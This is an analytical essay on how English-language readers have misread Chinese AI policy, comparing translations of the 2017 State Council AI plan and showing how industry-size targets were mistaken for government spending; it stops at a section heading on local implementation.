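# Western misreadings of Chinese AI policy and the case for specialist analysts

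## How Chinese AI policy is written and how it reaches English readers

Chinese AI policy consists of the plans, rules and instructions through which the Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese government steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. English-language debate about it relies on a few texts. The most prominent is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the "2017 plan"), which the State Council, China's cabinet, released in July 2017 with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Another is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the "generative AI measures"), which cover chatbots and similar services. They took effect in August 2023, after a stricter draft that April. In August 2025 the State Council issued its opinions on spreading AI through the economy and society (the "AI+ opinions"), and in March 2026 the national legislature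 approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030.

Within months of the 2017 plan's release, American generals and AI entrepreneurs were citing it as evidence that the United States was losing this century's "space race", according to *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018) from MacroPolo, a think tank on China's economy. Specialists have since complained that foreign commentators misread such documents. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) objected that outsiders either dismiss China's AI rules as meaningless or use them as a political prop. If that is right, one obvious remedy is more people who can read the originals. Judging the complaint requires some knowledge of what kind of documents these are.

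### Who issues what

China has a Party hierarchy and a state hierarchy, with the Party on top. A document's weight depends on how high its issuer stands and on whether the text has legal force, and the two often come apart. Roughly from the top down:

| Document | Issuer | How binding | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party Congress report | Party Congress, every five years | Highest political authority; not law | The whole Party and government |
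| Politburo readout (the official summary of a closed meeting) | The Party's top leadership | A signal of priorities; rarely a specific order | Officials, who adjust their work to it |
| Five-year plan | Party recommends, State Council drafts, legislature approves | Binding on government, but mostly broad | Ministries and local governments |
| Law or State Council regulation | Legislature; State Council | Legally binding | Everyone it covers |
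| State Council plan or opinions | State Council | An instruction to officials; not law | Ministries and provinces |
| Ministry rules | One or more ministries or agencies | Legally binding | The companies and people they cover |
| Local plan or measures | Province or city | Local rules bind locally; plans instruct officials | Local departments; those the rules cover |
| Draft for public comment | Usually the drafting agency | Not binding | Nobody yet |
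| State think-tank paper | Institutes under ministries | None | Nobody |
| Scholar's article | The author | None | Nobody |

Later plans must be based on the Party Congress report, and the Center for Strategic Translation's *How to Read a Party Congress Report* ranks no other statement of the Party's priorities above it. Between congresses, the Politburo usually meets monthly to discuss proposals and progress, and it also holds study sessions with outside experts, according to the Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026). Outsiders see only the readouts, which show what the leadership cares about but seldom what anyone will do about it. CSIS, a Washington think tank, treats the study sessions as a sign of the leadership's concerns. Parton (2022), in *China watching in the 'New Era'*, advises comparing any major speech or report with earlier ones, because language that looks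 new may have appeared a year or a decade before.

China's five-year plans begin with recommendations from the Party's Central Committee. The State Council then drafts the plan, and the National People's Congress, the legislature, reviews and approves it, according to Beijing Review. On 12 March 2026, the legislature wrote this system into a National Development Planning Law and approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026). China Policy's *Two Sessions* reports legislature official Zhou Guangquan's argument that the law strictly subordinates local and sector plans to the national one. But in *Forum* (2026), from DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, the analyst Paul Triolo describes five-year plans as "high-level guidance" that long ago lost their planning aura, and the translator Ben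 Murphy finds that the new one has many aspirations but few specifics.

The 2017 plan and the AI+ opinions rank a step lower and are addressed to state bodies. The Chinese text of the 2017 plan, the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), opens with a notice asking provincial governments, ministries and institutions directly under the State Council to implement the plan carefully. The AI+ opinions, in Chinese the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), go to the same list, which includes no companies or citizens. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* accordingly treats the AI+ opinions as a roadmap for ministries to carry out.

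Ministries and local governments have more freedom in carrying out the 2017 plan than the word "plan" suggests. MacroPolo's 2018 analysis calls it a "wish list". In English translation, its strategic objectives take up 530 words and its list of tasks 6,704. The tasks, which range from swarm intelligence to smart fisheries, are the part an ambitious mayor can use. According to MacroPolo's *The Plan*, the headline goal signals to local officials that promoting AI will bring rewards. Ministries and provinces then write their own documents. The industry ministry produced a three-year action plan, which appears in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). The Zhejiang Provincial Government's *浙江省新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), a provincial plan issued in December, cites the State Council's plan by number and tells cities and counties to carry it out in light of local conditions.

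A Chinese policy document can have more legal force than one issued at a higher level. In *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents*, Horsley distinguishes legislative documents (the legislature's laws, State Council regulations, and the rules of ministries and local governments) from other official papers, which number conservatively in the millions and are called "red-headed" documents after their letterhead. These also count as generally binding, though agencies have not had to follow the full rulemaking procedure to issue them. Wording can suggest how strict a text is. "Must" (*bixu* or *yao*) signals a firm requirement, while "should" (*ying*) is more typical of policy documents. So the generative AI measures, which came from a lower level than the 2017 plan, bind companies in a way that the plan does not.

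A reader can most easily go wrong with drafts. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has typically drafted AI rules, often with help from outside experts, then brought in other ministries to co-sign the final text. Its April 2023 draft on generative AI would have required both training data and output to be "true and accurate". Sheehan called that a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots. His paper came out on 10 July 2023, before the final rules, and now carries a note that they are "significantly less restrictive".

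Think-tank papers and scholars' articles are not binding, but they can influence later rules. Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" in which ideas pass, not always in order, through real-world events, Party ideology, public debate among experts, and the bureaucracy. He found that most of the activity on AI rules took place in the last two, and he saw little sign that Xi Jinping had managed the details. Provisions often traced back to academics or to bodies such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. A law professor's article may therefore be the first sign of a future rule, or it may be one side of a debate that the professor later loses.

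### From a State Council notice to a speech in Washington

The 2017 plan's route into English shows where meaning can shift. The State Council dated its notice 8 July and released it on 20 July. *China announces goal of AI leadership by 2030* (Mcdonald, 2017), an Associated Press story, appeared within a day, before a translation of the plan was available. It included its own rendering of a few sentences, including the aim of becoming "a principal world center" for AI innovation. The report was careful and included the caveat that the statement gave no details of financial commitments or legal changes. But a headline has no room for that caveat, and most readers at this stage had only the sentences a reporter had chosen.

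Twelve days after the plan's release, four specialists published DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). It gave every phrase an English equivalent that others could quote, so each choice of word mattered. The translators kept the heading of the State Council's notice but omitted the lines that name the addressees. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs kept those lines in its English version, *A New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). Without them, readers can mistake a memo to provincial governments for a declaration to the world.

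The summary came out the same day as the full translation, and the translators did not agree on what they had translated. In their joint brief, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, offered three readings. Rogier Creemers saw a legacy of central planning, "not a moonshot", with some phrases present only to soothe rival parts of the bureaucracy. Triolo and Graham Webster stressed the interest of a waning science ministry in staying relevant. Elsa Kania saw a detailed and well-funded agenda that might end with China "potentially surpassing the United States". All three are defensible, and a busy reader who carried away only one of them would have a very different plan in mind. (Years later, in DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*, the project suggested that the plan's drafters might themselves call their targets "educated guesses".)

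On 13 November, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company and head of a Pentagon advisory board, told a Washington audience that he had read the Chinese strategy and that it was "pretty simple". According to the transcript in CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he said that China would have caught up by 2020, would be "better than us" by 2025 and would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. He attributed this timeline to the Chinese government, but the government had not quite said this. In DigiChina's translation, the 2025 goal is for "some technologies and applications" to reach a world-leading level, and none of the three steps mentions the United States.

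Defense One then reported the speech under the headline *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), which presented Schmidt's summary of a Chinese target as his own forecast. When someone in the audience asked for his forecast, Schmidt said the American lead would probably last another five years and that China might have caught up by then. His answer covers only the period to 2022, so it does not contradict the headline, but it is much more cautious.

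### Kinds of misreading

From here on, "misreading" means an account of a document, whether alarming or reassuring, that the document's wording, context or legal status does not support.

A *mistranslation* is a misreading caused by an English word or phrase that does not match the meaning of the Chinese. The risk is greatest where one Chinese word covers two English ones. For example, *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so a translator has to choose. Some variations in wording do not affect the meaning, such as DigiChina's change from "Next Generation" to "New Generation" in its name for the 2017 plan.

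*Selective reading* means quoting accurately while leaving out passages that change what the quotation shows. The 2017 plan contains a call to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in international competition over AI. It also lists what China lacks, including high-end chips, original results in basic theory and enough top talent. Someone who wants to portray China as either unstoppable or lagging can find support by quoting only one of these passages.

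A *strengthened paraphrase* restates a text in words that claim more than the text does. Schmidt's summary is one, and specialists produce them too. The AI+ opinions set a goal that the adoption rate of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications should pass 90 percent by 2030. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer 2025), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, turned that rate into a share of the whole economy in its headline. The commentary argued that the effort would fail and that Washington should not panic, but its headline still overstated the goal.

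Another misreading is *treating a target as spending or as a result*. The State Council's target for 2030 was a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. That is how large officials hope the industry will become, so a writer who reports that China "is investing" that sum has misread it. A target also doesn't show that anything has been achieved. Parton points out that Beijing had announced a property tax several times over a decade without making any progress.

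The last kind is *mistaking a document's status*, such as treating a draft as law, a scholar's article as the government's position, or a plan as a command that every company must obey. Readers can also underrate a document's authority, as do the commentators Sheehan describes who dismiss binding regulations because Xi could ignore them.

### Three questions

People arguing about Chinese AI policy tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether English-language readers misread the texts. The second is whether those misreadings produced the arms race framing, the claim that China and the United States are in a contest for AI supremacy that one side will win, so slowing down means losing. The third is whether these problems would be fixed by having more specialist analysts, who read Chinese policy in the original and know the institutions well enough to judge how much a policy matters.

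Comparing the Chinese text of each document with the English can show whether it was misread, but not whether the errors mattered. The race framing might have taken hold anyway because of commercial rivalry or military planning, and someone who read the 2017 plan accurately would still find the sentence "AI has become a new focus of international competition". Defense One reported that Schmidt himself disliked the term "arms race". To blame the misreadings, one has to show that people would have talked or acted differently if they had read every line correctly.

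Even if they would have, more specialists would help only if the errors came from a shortage of expertise and corrections reached the people making the speeches. The 2017 case gives reason to doubt both. When Schmidt spoke, a full translation had been public for more than three months, along with Creemers's warning against seeing the plan merely as "a Chinese ploy for world domination".

The case for specialists would hold even if there were no AI arms race. Sheehan says China's AI rules are worth studying because they will shape the products China exports and because other governments can learn from how they work, and neither reason depends on a race.

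## What the 2017 plan says and how its key phrases were translated

The Chinese text of the State Council's 2017 plan gives three reasons for acting before it sets targets. The first is competition. The drafters say the major developed countries treat AI as a way to strengthen their economies and security, so China should plan for it at the national level too. The second is growth, which had slowed to what officials called the "new normal". The third is a group of social problems, including an aging population and strained natural resources. Here the drafters also hope AI will help officials detect shifts in public psychology early and keep society stable.

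They then turn to the risks, which include upheaval in employment, violations of privacy and damage to social ethics. Next they take stock of where China stands. They rank it second in the world for research papers and patents and describe its speech and image recognition as world-leading, but they concede that Chinese AI as a whole still trails that of the developed countries. Three steps follow. Each has a target for the size of the industry and goals of other kinds, which in fairly literal English are:

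| By | Technology | Economy | Law and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Overall technology and application keep pace with the world's advanced level | The AI industry reaches the international "first echelon" and becomes an important new source of growth | First ethical norms and rules in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications reach a world-leading level | AI becomes the main force behind industrial upgrading | First laws; an ability to assess and control AI safety and security |
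| 2030 | Theory, technology and application reach a world-leading level overall; China becomes 世界主要人工智能创新中心 | The industry's competitiveness reaches a world-leading level | A more complete system of laws and norms |

The 2017 plan describes its 2030 target as a foundation for later joining the front rank of innovative nations. It calls for officials to review progress every year and adjust the plan as the technology changes.

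### "Primary", "premier" or "major"

Translators have put the Chinese phrase in the 2030 row into English in at least half a dozen ways. Its five words are 世界 (world), 主要 (main or major), 人工智能 (artificial intelligence), 创新 (innovation) and 中心 (center). Chinese has no articles, and its nouns usually have the same form in the singular and plural, so the phrase can mean that China will be the world's main center for AI innovation or that it will be one of the main ones.

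The plan's other uses of 主要 support different readings. The phrase 世界主要发达国家 means the world's major developed countries, of which there are several, and it has the same structure as the 2030 goal. But the 2025 goal is for AI to become the 主要动力 (main driving force) of industrial upgrading, which suggests only one. DigiChina's translation uses "major" in the first case, "main" in the second and "primary" for the 2030 goal. Adding 最 (most) or 之一 (one of) to the 2030 goal would have removed the ambiguity. It is unclear whether the vagueness was deliberate.

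DigiChina's wording, "the world's primary AI innovation center", implies that there can be only one. Elsa Kania, one of its four translators, preferred "premier". Within days of the plan's release, Kania wrote in *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (The Diplomat, 2017) that China wanted to become the "premier global AI innovation center". The word also appears in Kania's part of the translators' joint commentary and in *China's AI Agenda Advances* (CNAS, February 2018). The Foundation for Law and International Affairs translated the phrase as "the major artificial intelligence innovation center of the world", which is odd English because "the" singles out one center while "major" implies others. Some later work also uses "major", including *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (Wang, Jo and Mimno, 2026), a study of language models that mentions the plan only as background.

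The choice between "a" and "the" matters at least as much as the adjective. Changing "a premier center" to "the premier center" turns praise into a ranking. Kania wrote "the" in the July article and "a" in the joint commentary. The Associated Press's "a principal world center" is probably the closest of these to the Chinese, because it conveys importance without implying that China will be the only such center.

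Chinese outlets' English wording also differed. *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (State Council, 2017), an English summary posted on the government's website the day the plan was released, gives the goal as "a global innovation center". Zhang's (2017) report in the state newspaper China Daily, *China issues guideline for developing artificial intelligence*, has "an innovation center". In Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), a vice minister of science linked the plan to making China "a global leader in science and technology".

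But the state broadcaster CGTN used "the world's premier AI innovation center" in *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030* (Wang, 2017). The report credits Reuters for some of its content, so the wording may not have been CGTN's own. China Daily (2020) later reported on a paper in which 12 Chinese experts predicted that China would be the "top" AI innovation center by 2030.

The evidence leans toward "a major center". The closest parallel in the text is plural, and the government's own English summary uses "a". Officials writing for foreigners have a motive to sound modest, but that does not obviously explain the "a", because the same summary openly states that the military should use AI. "Primary" is still a permissible translation, although it removes an ambiguity in the Chinese, which is a lesser fault than getting the meaning wrong.

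If every English reader had seen "a major center" instead, the sentence would still have begun with the goal of a world-leading level, which nobody disputes. But it would no longer have suggested that only one country can hold the position, so that China's rise requires America's demotion. That suggestion matters, but the alarmed accounts of July 2017 did not get it from DigiChina, whose translation came out later. The South China Morning Post ran the headline *World dominance in three steps*. Reuters ran *China aims to become world leader in AI, challenges U.S. dominance* (Cadell and Jourdan, 2017). The New York Times wrote of a plan to "surpass its rivals technologically", according to an extract on Slashdot (*Beijing Wants AI To Be Made In China By 2030*).

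Some writers who used the stronger adjectives were also fairly calm about the plan. Kania's 2018 article uses "premier" but warns that others have "hyped and sensationalized" China's progress. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) quotes "primary", calls the goal "attention-grabbing" and describes a bureaucracy "lurching into motion" behind companies that had been investing for years. "Primary" may have had more effect on people who knew the plan only in translation. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute republished DigiChina's version under the title *In Their Own Words*.

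The plan's goal for 2030 is for AI theory, technology and application to reach a world-leading level 总体, meaning overall or on the whole, which allows for fields where China still lags. Both full translations, by DigiChina and the Foundation, omit this qualifier. A Chinese law portal's entry for the State Council plan keeps it in the phrase "will generally be world-leading". The Foundation also understated the goal for the AI industry, translating its "leading" level in 2030 as "advanced". Since "advanced" is the goal for 2020, readers of that translation would think the plan expected little progress from the industry over the following ten years.

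### First-mover advantage, commanding heights and strategic initiative

One aim in the plan's opening lines is to build a 先发优势, an advantage (优势) that comes from setting out first (先发). Both translations use the standard English equivalent, "first-mover advantage", a business term for what a company gains by entering a market early. Chinese also has an opposite term, 后发优势, for the advantage a latecomer gets by learning from others, so a Chinese reader can see in 先发优势 a wish to stop being the latecomer. In either language, the phrase implies rivals but not that anyone wins for good.

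"Commanding heights" is also accurate. A 制高点 is high ground from which an army controls the land around it, and one of the 2030 goals is to occupy the 制高点 of AI technology. The metaphor is competitive in Chinese too, since two armies cannot hold the same hill. But Chinese planners use it habitually. Kania's article for CNAS mentions an August 2016 science plan that called for seizing the "high ground" in international science, when AI was not yet among the top-level projects. The phrase is therefore weak evidence of a special design on AI, because officials use such language about science in general.

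Some military metaphors sound more aggressive in English than in Chinese. The drafters call innovation capacity their 主攻方向, which literally means "main direction of attack" but ordinarily just means "main focus". DigiChina translates it as "main direction of attack" in one place and "directions for the main thrust" in another.

The plan's drafters want China to hold the 战略主动, or strategic initiative, in international competition over AI. In military language, having the initiative (主动) means setting the pace instead of reacting to an opponent. One sentence earlier, the drafters use a stronger word for what the developed countries are after, 主导权, which means the leading or dominant role. DigiChina and the Foundation both translate 主导权 as "the initiative", so an English reader can't tell that the drafters attribute the wish for dominance to other countries and give China the milder aim. That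 contrast may be self-serving, since governments like to describe their rivals as the ambitious ones. But quoting the plan as if China had exactly the same aim as the others is not quite faithful to the text.

A speech by Xi Jinping also supports the competitive reading. In October 2018 he told a Politburo study session that AI was a strategic lever for winning the initiative (主动权) in global technological competition. Johnson (2025) translates the verb, 赢得, as "seize", where "win" would be more literal, but the sentence is about competition either way.

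At least once, DigiChina's translation made the plan sound less competitive. The drafters urge China to 抢占先机, which means to get in ahead of others. DigiChina translated this as "seize the opportunity", which leaves out the idea of competing with others.

### What Schmidt added

In the CNAS transcript, Schmidt wrongly says the plan was released "a month ago". His summary gives the three dates in the plan correctly but misstates what the plan says about them.

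He said that China would "have caught up" by 2020. This fairly summarizes the plan's goal of keeping pace with the world's advanced level, and Chinese state media had told foreign readers much the same thing. Zhang used "catch up", and Wang wrote that China would be "at the same level as leading countries like the US".

His summary for 2025, "better than us", is the least accurate of the three, because it drops the plan's "some". According to the plan, China already led the world in speech and image recognition in 2017, and the 2025 goal was to lead in more fields. If leading in some fields counts as being better than the United States, then by the plan's account China was already better when Schmidt spoke. Others had dropped "some" before him. In July, Cadell and Jourdan gave 2025 as the date for China to become "a world-leader". A month after the plan's release, Laskai gave the same date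 for a "world leader" in *Beijing's AI Strategy*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations.

Schmidt said that by 2030 China would "dominate the industries of AI". The plan does call for the industry's competitiveness to reach a world-leading level, but 领先 (leading) means being out in front, and other countries may be there too. A country can also be the main source of new ideas in AI without dominating the industries that use them, so even DigiChina's "primary AI innovation center" would not justify "dominate". Others went as far as Schmidt. Global Trade Alert (2017), a database of trade measures, summarized the goal as "unquestioned world leader", though nothing in the Chinese corresponds to "unquestioned".

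The plan uses 主导, the Chinese word for "dominate" or "lead" in this sense, but not in the 2030 goals. The word describes the role of the market, what developed countries want, and the part that Chinese companies might play in writing international standards.

Schmidt's next remarks may explain the word. He asked whether Americans weren't "the ones in charge of AI dominance", compared the moment to Sputnik, and called for a national strategy, more research money and easier immigration for scientists. He described the American position as dominance and seems to have assumed that China wanted the same thing. Defense One went further, reporting that in his view China was positioning itself to "devour" the American advantage. His statement that China would use AI for both commercial and military purposes was better supported, because the plan provides for both.

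### What the summaries left out

Neither the South China Morning Post's report on "world dominance" nor the government's English summary mentions the plan's admissions of weakness. They do appear on CGTN, where Wang lists shortages of high-end chips, equipment, software and trained people. DigiChina's translation includes the admissions but softens them. The drafters write that China lacks major original results and that its gap with developed countries is fairly large (差距较大) in basic theory, core algorithms, chips and several other areas. DigiChina merged the two clauses and lost the statement that the gap is large. The Foundation's translators kept it as "huge gaps", which is a little too strong.

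Most summaries also understate how much of the plan concerns ordinary public services. Its section on health and aging covers surgical robots, AI monitoring of epidemics, smart communities for the elderly and assistants that provide emotional companionship. Other passages cover smart courts, traffic control and pollution monitoring. Creemers thought such services mattered most to the planners, and gave the rising cost of health care in an aging country as an example. But the same part of the plan also covers police equipment, biometric identification and counterterrorism, so a reassuring summary that mentions only the companions for the elderly is just as selective.

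The plan addresses ethics and safety in all three steps and in separate sections. It calls for rules on who is liable when AI causes harm, codes of conduct for designers, supervision of both the design and use of algorithms, and international research on machines that escape human purposes (the Chinese term, 机器人异化, literally means "robot alienation"). Officials are to watch AI's effects on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the longer term. News reports in July mostly ignored these provisions.

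DigiChina's translators made some of their clearest errors in the 2017 plan. They translated one of the risks of AI as an impact on "legal and social theories", but the Chinese word is 伦理 (ethics). They seem to have misread it as 理论 (theory), which has similar characters in the opposite order. In the statement of guiding ideas, they left out a clause about looking ahead to risks. They also reversed "AI development centered on the sustainable development of humanity", making AI the center of humanity's sustainable development. These errors don't change the plan's targets, but a reader who relied on the translation would think its drafters were less concerned about risk than they were.

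Friendly accounts of the plan tend to omit national defense, which is a field of application in both the 2025 and 2030 goals. Civil-military integration is the shortest of the plan's six areas of work, with a single paragraph. In it the drafters call for regular coordination between universities, companies and the arms industry, and for AI to support command decisions, military equipment and 军事推演 (war-gaming). They also call for defense research to be applied to civilian uses. The State Council's English summary translates 军事推演 as "drills", and Kania's commentary translates it as "military deduction", which few English readers will understand.

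The New York Times extract on Slashdot and Wang's CGTN report contain almost the same sentence about China investing heavily to push to the front in AI. In the Times extract the beneficiaries are China's "companies, government and military", while in Wang's report they are "companies and local governments". Leaving out the military does not always make an account reassuring, since Laskai doesn't mention it either and still calls the plan China's "opening salvo in the global race to dominate AI".

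### The translators' three readings

The commentary by Creemers and colleagues is a useful test of how much depends on wording, because they disagreed about a text they had translated together.

Creemers saw a legacy of central planning in the plan's method of dividing up problems. Planners identify a central problem, at that time the gap between people's material needs and China's lagging productivity, and then derive smaller problems from it level by level. AI is a tool for solving many of these. Creemers described the plan as a "Santa's list" with little on how to achieve anything except by spending money. It was "not a moonshot", in Creemers's view, because landing on the Moon was one clear objective. But Creemers did not think the plan was empty and expected officials to put considerable resources into it.

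Triolo and Webster inferred that the science ministry wanted to stay relevant because it got a new office to promote the plan and because the text tied AI to nearly every other major science program. Laskai independently came to a similar view and worried that the ministry would add another layer of bureaucracy. Triolo and Webster expected leadership to come mostly from private companies, which had the data and could pay for talent. They also doubted that one country could lead in AI as a whole. A company might build the world's best language software for Chinese users, for example, but have nothing to sell in other languages. If no single country could lead, there would be several main centers, whatever 主要 means.

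Kania's section treats the plan as a serious bid to lead and gives the most space to the military, including the hope of using AI to change how wars are fought. But Kania often qualifies her claims, writing that China "may have the potential" to lead and that turning civilian breakthroughs to military use would "not necessarily be straightforward".

The three readings rest on different judgments about whether Chinese officials would do what they had written, and neither a more accurate translation nor a more complete summary would settle that. Kania's July article in The Diplomat covers more than almost any other early account, including health care, ethics, civil-military integration and the admitted gaps, and it still concludes that China might surpass the United States.

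### Mistranslation or selection

The English versions of the 2017 plan contain mistranslations. They leave out "overall", the description of a gap as "fairly large", and some words on ethics. These omissions all make China look somewhat more confident, or less cautious, than the Chinese text does. "Primary" has a similar effect, though it is a defensible translation. Together, these choices could slightly change a careful reader's impression.

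The translations explain very little of the alarm. The strongest headlines came out before either DigiChina's translation or its choice of adjective could have influenced them. Reporters' own translations were sometimes milder than the stories around them, as the Associated Press's was. Schmidt's two serious errors, dropping "some" from the 2025 goal and adding "dominate" to the 2030 one, have no basis in DigiChina's English. The omitted material on chips, ethics rules and the army is all there in English, so translation doesn't explain its absence. Most of the errors about the 2017 plan came from selective reading and paraphrases that strengthened its wording. A reader with no Chinese could have caught nearly all of them by reading the three steps to the end.

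## How targets were taken for spending, and plans for results

A reader can understand every word of the 2017 plan and still get its numbers wrong. Each of its three steps has one target for the size of the "core" AI industry and another for the related industries that planners expected AI to stimulate. At the exchange rate of the time, about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, they are:

| By | Core AI industry | Related industries |
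|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 150 billion yuan ($22 billion) | Over 1 trillion yuan ($150 billion) |
| 2025 | Over 400 billion yuan ($60 billion) | Over 5 trillion yuan ($750 billion) |
| 2030 | Over 1 trillion yuan ($150 billion) | Over 10 trillion yuan ($1.5 trillion) |

The plan's term for these amounts is 规模 (scale). In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Jeffrey Ding read it as gross output, the value of everything an industry produces. So the 1 trillion yuan for 2030 is roughly what Chinese AI companies would sell that year, including sales to government offices. It is not a government budget. The state could reach the target with little spending if private companies grew fast enough, and heavy spending would not guarantee it.

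DigiChina's English translation makes the 2020 targets harder to follow. It has the core industry exceeding 150 billion yuan "and exceeding 1 trillion RMB as driven by the scale of related industries", as if the same industry would reach both figures. In the Chinese, the core industry drives related industries past 1 trillion yuan. But DigiChina uses "scale" throughout, and nothing in these lines suggests spending.

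### How $150 billion turned into a budget

The mistake appeared in the earliest coverage of the plan. On 21 July 2017, a day after the plan's release, Pachal (2017) wrote on Mashable, in *China thinks it can build better AI than Google*, that China was "willing to bet $150 billion" on AI. The article's next paragraph correctly describes a $150 billion domestic industry by 2030. The full headline said China would get there "by spending tons of money".

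Real news about spending appeared alongside the targets, which made the two easy to confuse. *China announces major AI plans, hopes to become world leader by 2030*, in the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, correctly gave the goal as an industry worth nearly $150 billion. It then cited a New York Times report that Beijing was also preparing a multibillion-dollar investment program for AI research and start-ups. A hurried reader could mistake the $150 billion for the size of the investment.

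During the Party Congress that October, the South China Morning Post published *China aims to outspend the world in artificial intelligence*, whose headline went further than its text. The article gives the industry target and China's total R&D spending for 2016, which was 1.57 trillion yuan across all technologies, but no figure for AI spending by China or any other country.

The error also entered academic work. Kalenzi (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain*, wrote that the plan envisions spending $150 billion and cited the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. More recently, Asia Business Outlook's *China's $98B AI push spurs global competition and innovation* made a similar error, saying that government funding would "contribute up to $56 billion" to the $150 billion industry. The $56 billion comes from a bank's forecast of capital spending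 in 2025 alone and is unrelated to the 2030 target.

How misleading the error is depends on the period a reader assumes the $150 billion covers. Spread over the thirteen years from 2017 to 2030, it would be less than $12 billion a year, which is high for 2017 but not absurd. As an annual sum, it would be more than twice what the Chinese state spent on all research in 2018.

Another inflated figure, unrelated to the plan, came from the US Air Force general VeraLinn Jamieson. In July 2018 Jamieson estimated China's "total spending for artificial intelligence systems" at $12 billion in 2017 and predicted that it would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. Jamieson did not say that this was government money or research money, and never published a method. A year later, two writers in The Hill compared the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research. Acharya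 and Arnold (2019) traced this history in an endnote to *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, and the paper's own estimate became the standard correction.

### What the Chinese state has spent

Beijing has never given a clear figure for its total AI investment, as The Star's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* (2019) pointed out. Acharya and Arnold, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, therefore took the finance ministry's figures for public research and development in 2018, 436.7 billion yuan ($63.3 billion), and estimated how much of it went to AI.

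For basic research, they used grants from China's main science foundation, of which AI made up 1 to 3 percent. For applied research, they searched the descriptions of 594 projects in government funding calls. Only 22 passed a strict test for AI, while 85 passed a loose one that counted robots and anything "smart", so they estimated AI's share of the money at 3 to 10 percent. For military research, they had almost no data, so they took the science spending that the ministry had not itemized, assumed that some or all of it was military, and applied similar percentages.

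Acharya and Arnold estimated that the Chinese government spent between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research. They had "very low certainty" in this range, but were far more confident that spending did not reach tens of billions a year, because AI would then have taken up a huge share of all public research spending. The US government planned to spend about $1 billion on civilian AI research and $4 billion on military AI research in fiscal 2020, so the two governments were spending on roughly the same scale.

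Acharya and Arnold made a separate estimate for guidance funds, which are state-backed venture funds that put in some public money and try to attract much more from private investors. Their estimate suggests that little of an announced sum may reach AI. They found 48 funds with some plausible connection to AI, with targets totaling $628 billion. Chinese guidance funds had raised no more than a third of their targets, which leaves at most $209 billion. If the 48 funds invested a fifth of that in a year, a fast pace, they would have spent about $40 billion across all technologies. Acharya and Arnold guessed that AI got 5 to 20 percent of this, or $2 billion to $8 billion, and suspected that even that range was too high.

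The city of Tianjin announced a $15 billion AI fund in 2018, and American commentators compared it with federal research spending. Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, objected that the fund did not appear to be annual, to be limited to research or to central government money, or even to be actual spending.

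Colvin and colleagues' own study could be misread to understate China's spending. They applied the US government's definition of AI research to three Chinese civilian programs and could identify only $138 million for 2018. CSET's looser tests gave $211 million to $452 million for the same programs. The $138 million is a lower bound, and no one had been able to examine most of China's public research budget. Colvin and colleagues concluded that a credible national total was impossible, so quoting their figure as China's AI budget would be as serious an error as Pachal's misreading of the industry target.

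CSET's estimate of a "few billion dollars" is now also out of date. Bank of America forecast that China's capital spending on AI would reach $84 billion to $98 billion in 2025, with $56 billion from the government and $24 billion from internet companies, according to Tech Wire Asia. Capital spending includes data centers and equipment as well as research, so the forecast does not show that CSET was wrong about 2018. But anyone who cites the 2019 study to rebut alarmed claims that China spends tens of billions on AI today is using an old estimate of a narrower category of spending.

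The $56 billion figure is also somewhat doubtful. It equals about 400 billion yuan, a third of what Beijing budgeted for all science and technology that year (1.24 trillion yuan, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*). The bank may have counted money from outside that budget, such as state-backed funds.

CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, a summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, gives a newer estimate that guidance funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Beijing only began to favor these funds around 2014. If most of the money came after that, the average would be about $18 billion a year, well above CSET's ceiling for 2018. The two counts may define an AI firm differently, but CSET's estimate for these funds could have been too low.

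The same index puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. But the index warns that private data "likely understates" Chinese spending because it excludes state funds, The Next Web (2026) reported. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), from the security company Recorded Future, judged that Beijing likely outspends Washington in government spending on AI.

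State-owned companies are the largest remaining problem. Colvin and colleagues treated them as businesses because nobody could tell which part of their spending came from government pressure. That choice now matters a great deal because firms such as China Mobile would run most of a planned network of data centers, according to Reuters' *China Prepares $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout*, which relays a Bloomberg story. Whether that would be public or private spending is debatable. The plan is also still in early discussion, so a writer who adds the $295 billion to what China spends on AI is repeating the 2017 mistake.

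### How a plan becomes a local project

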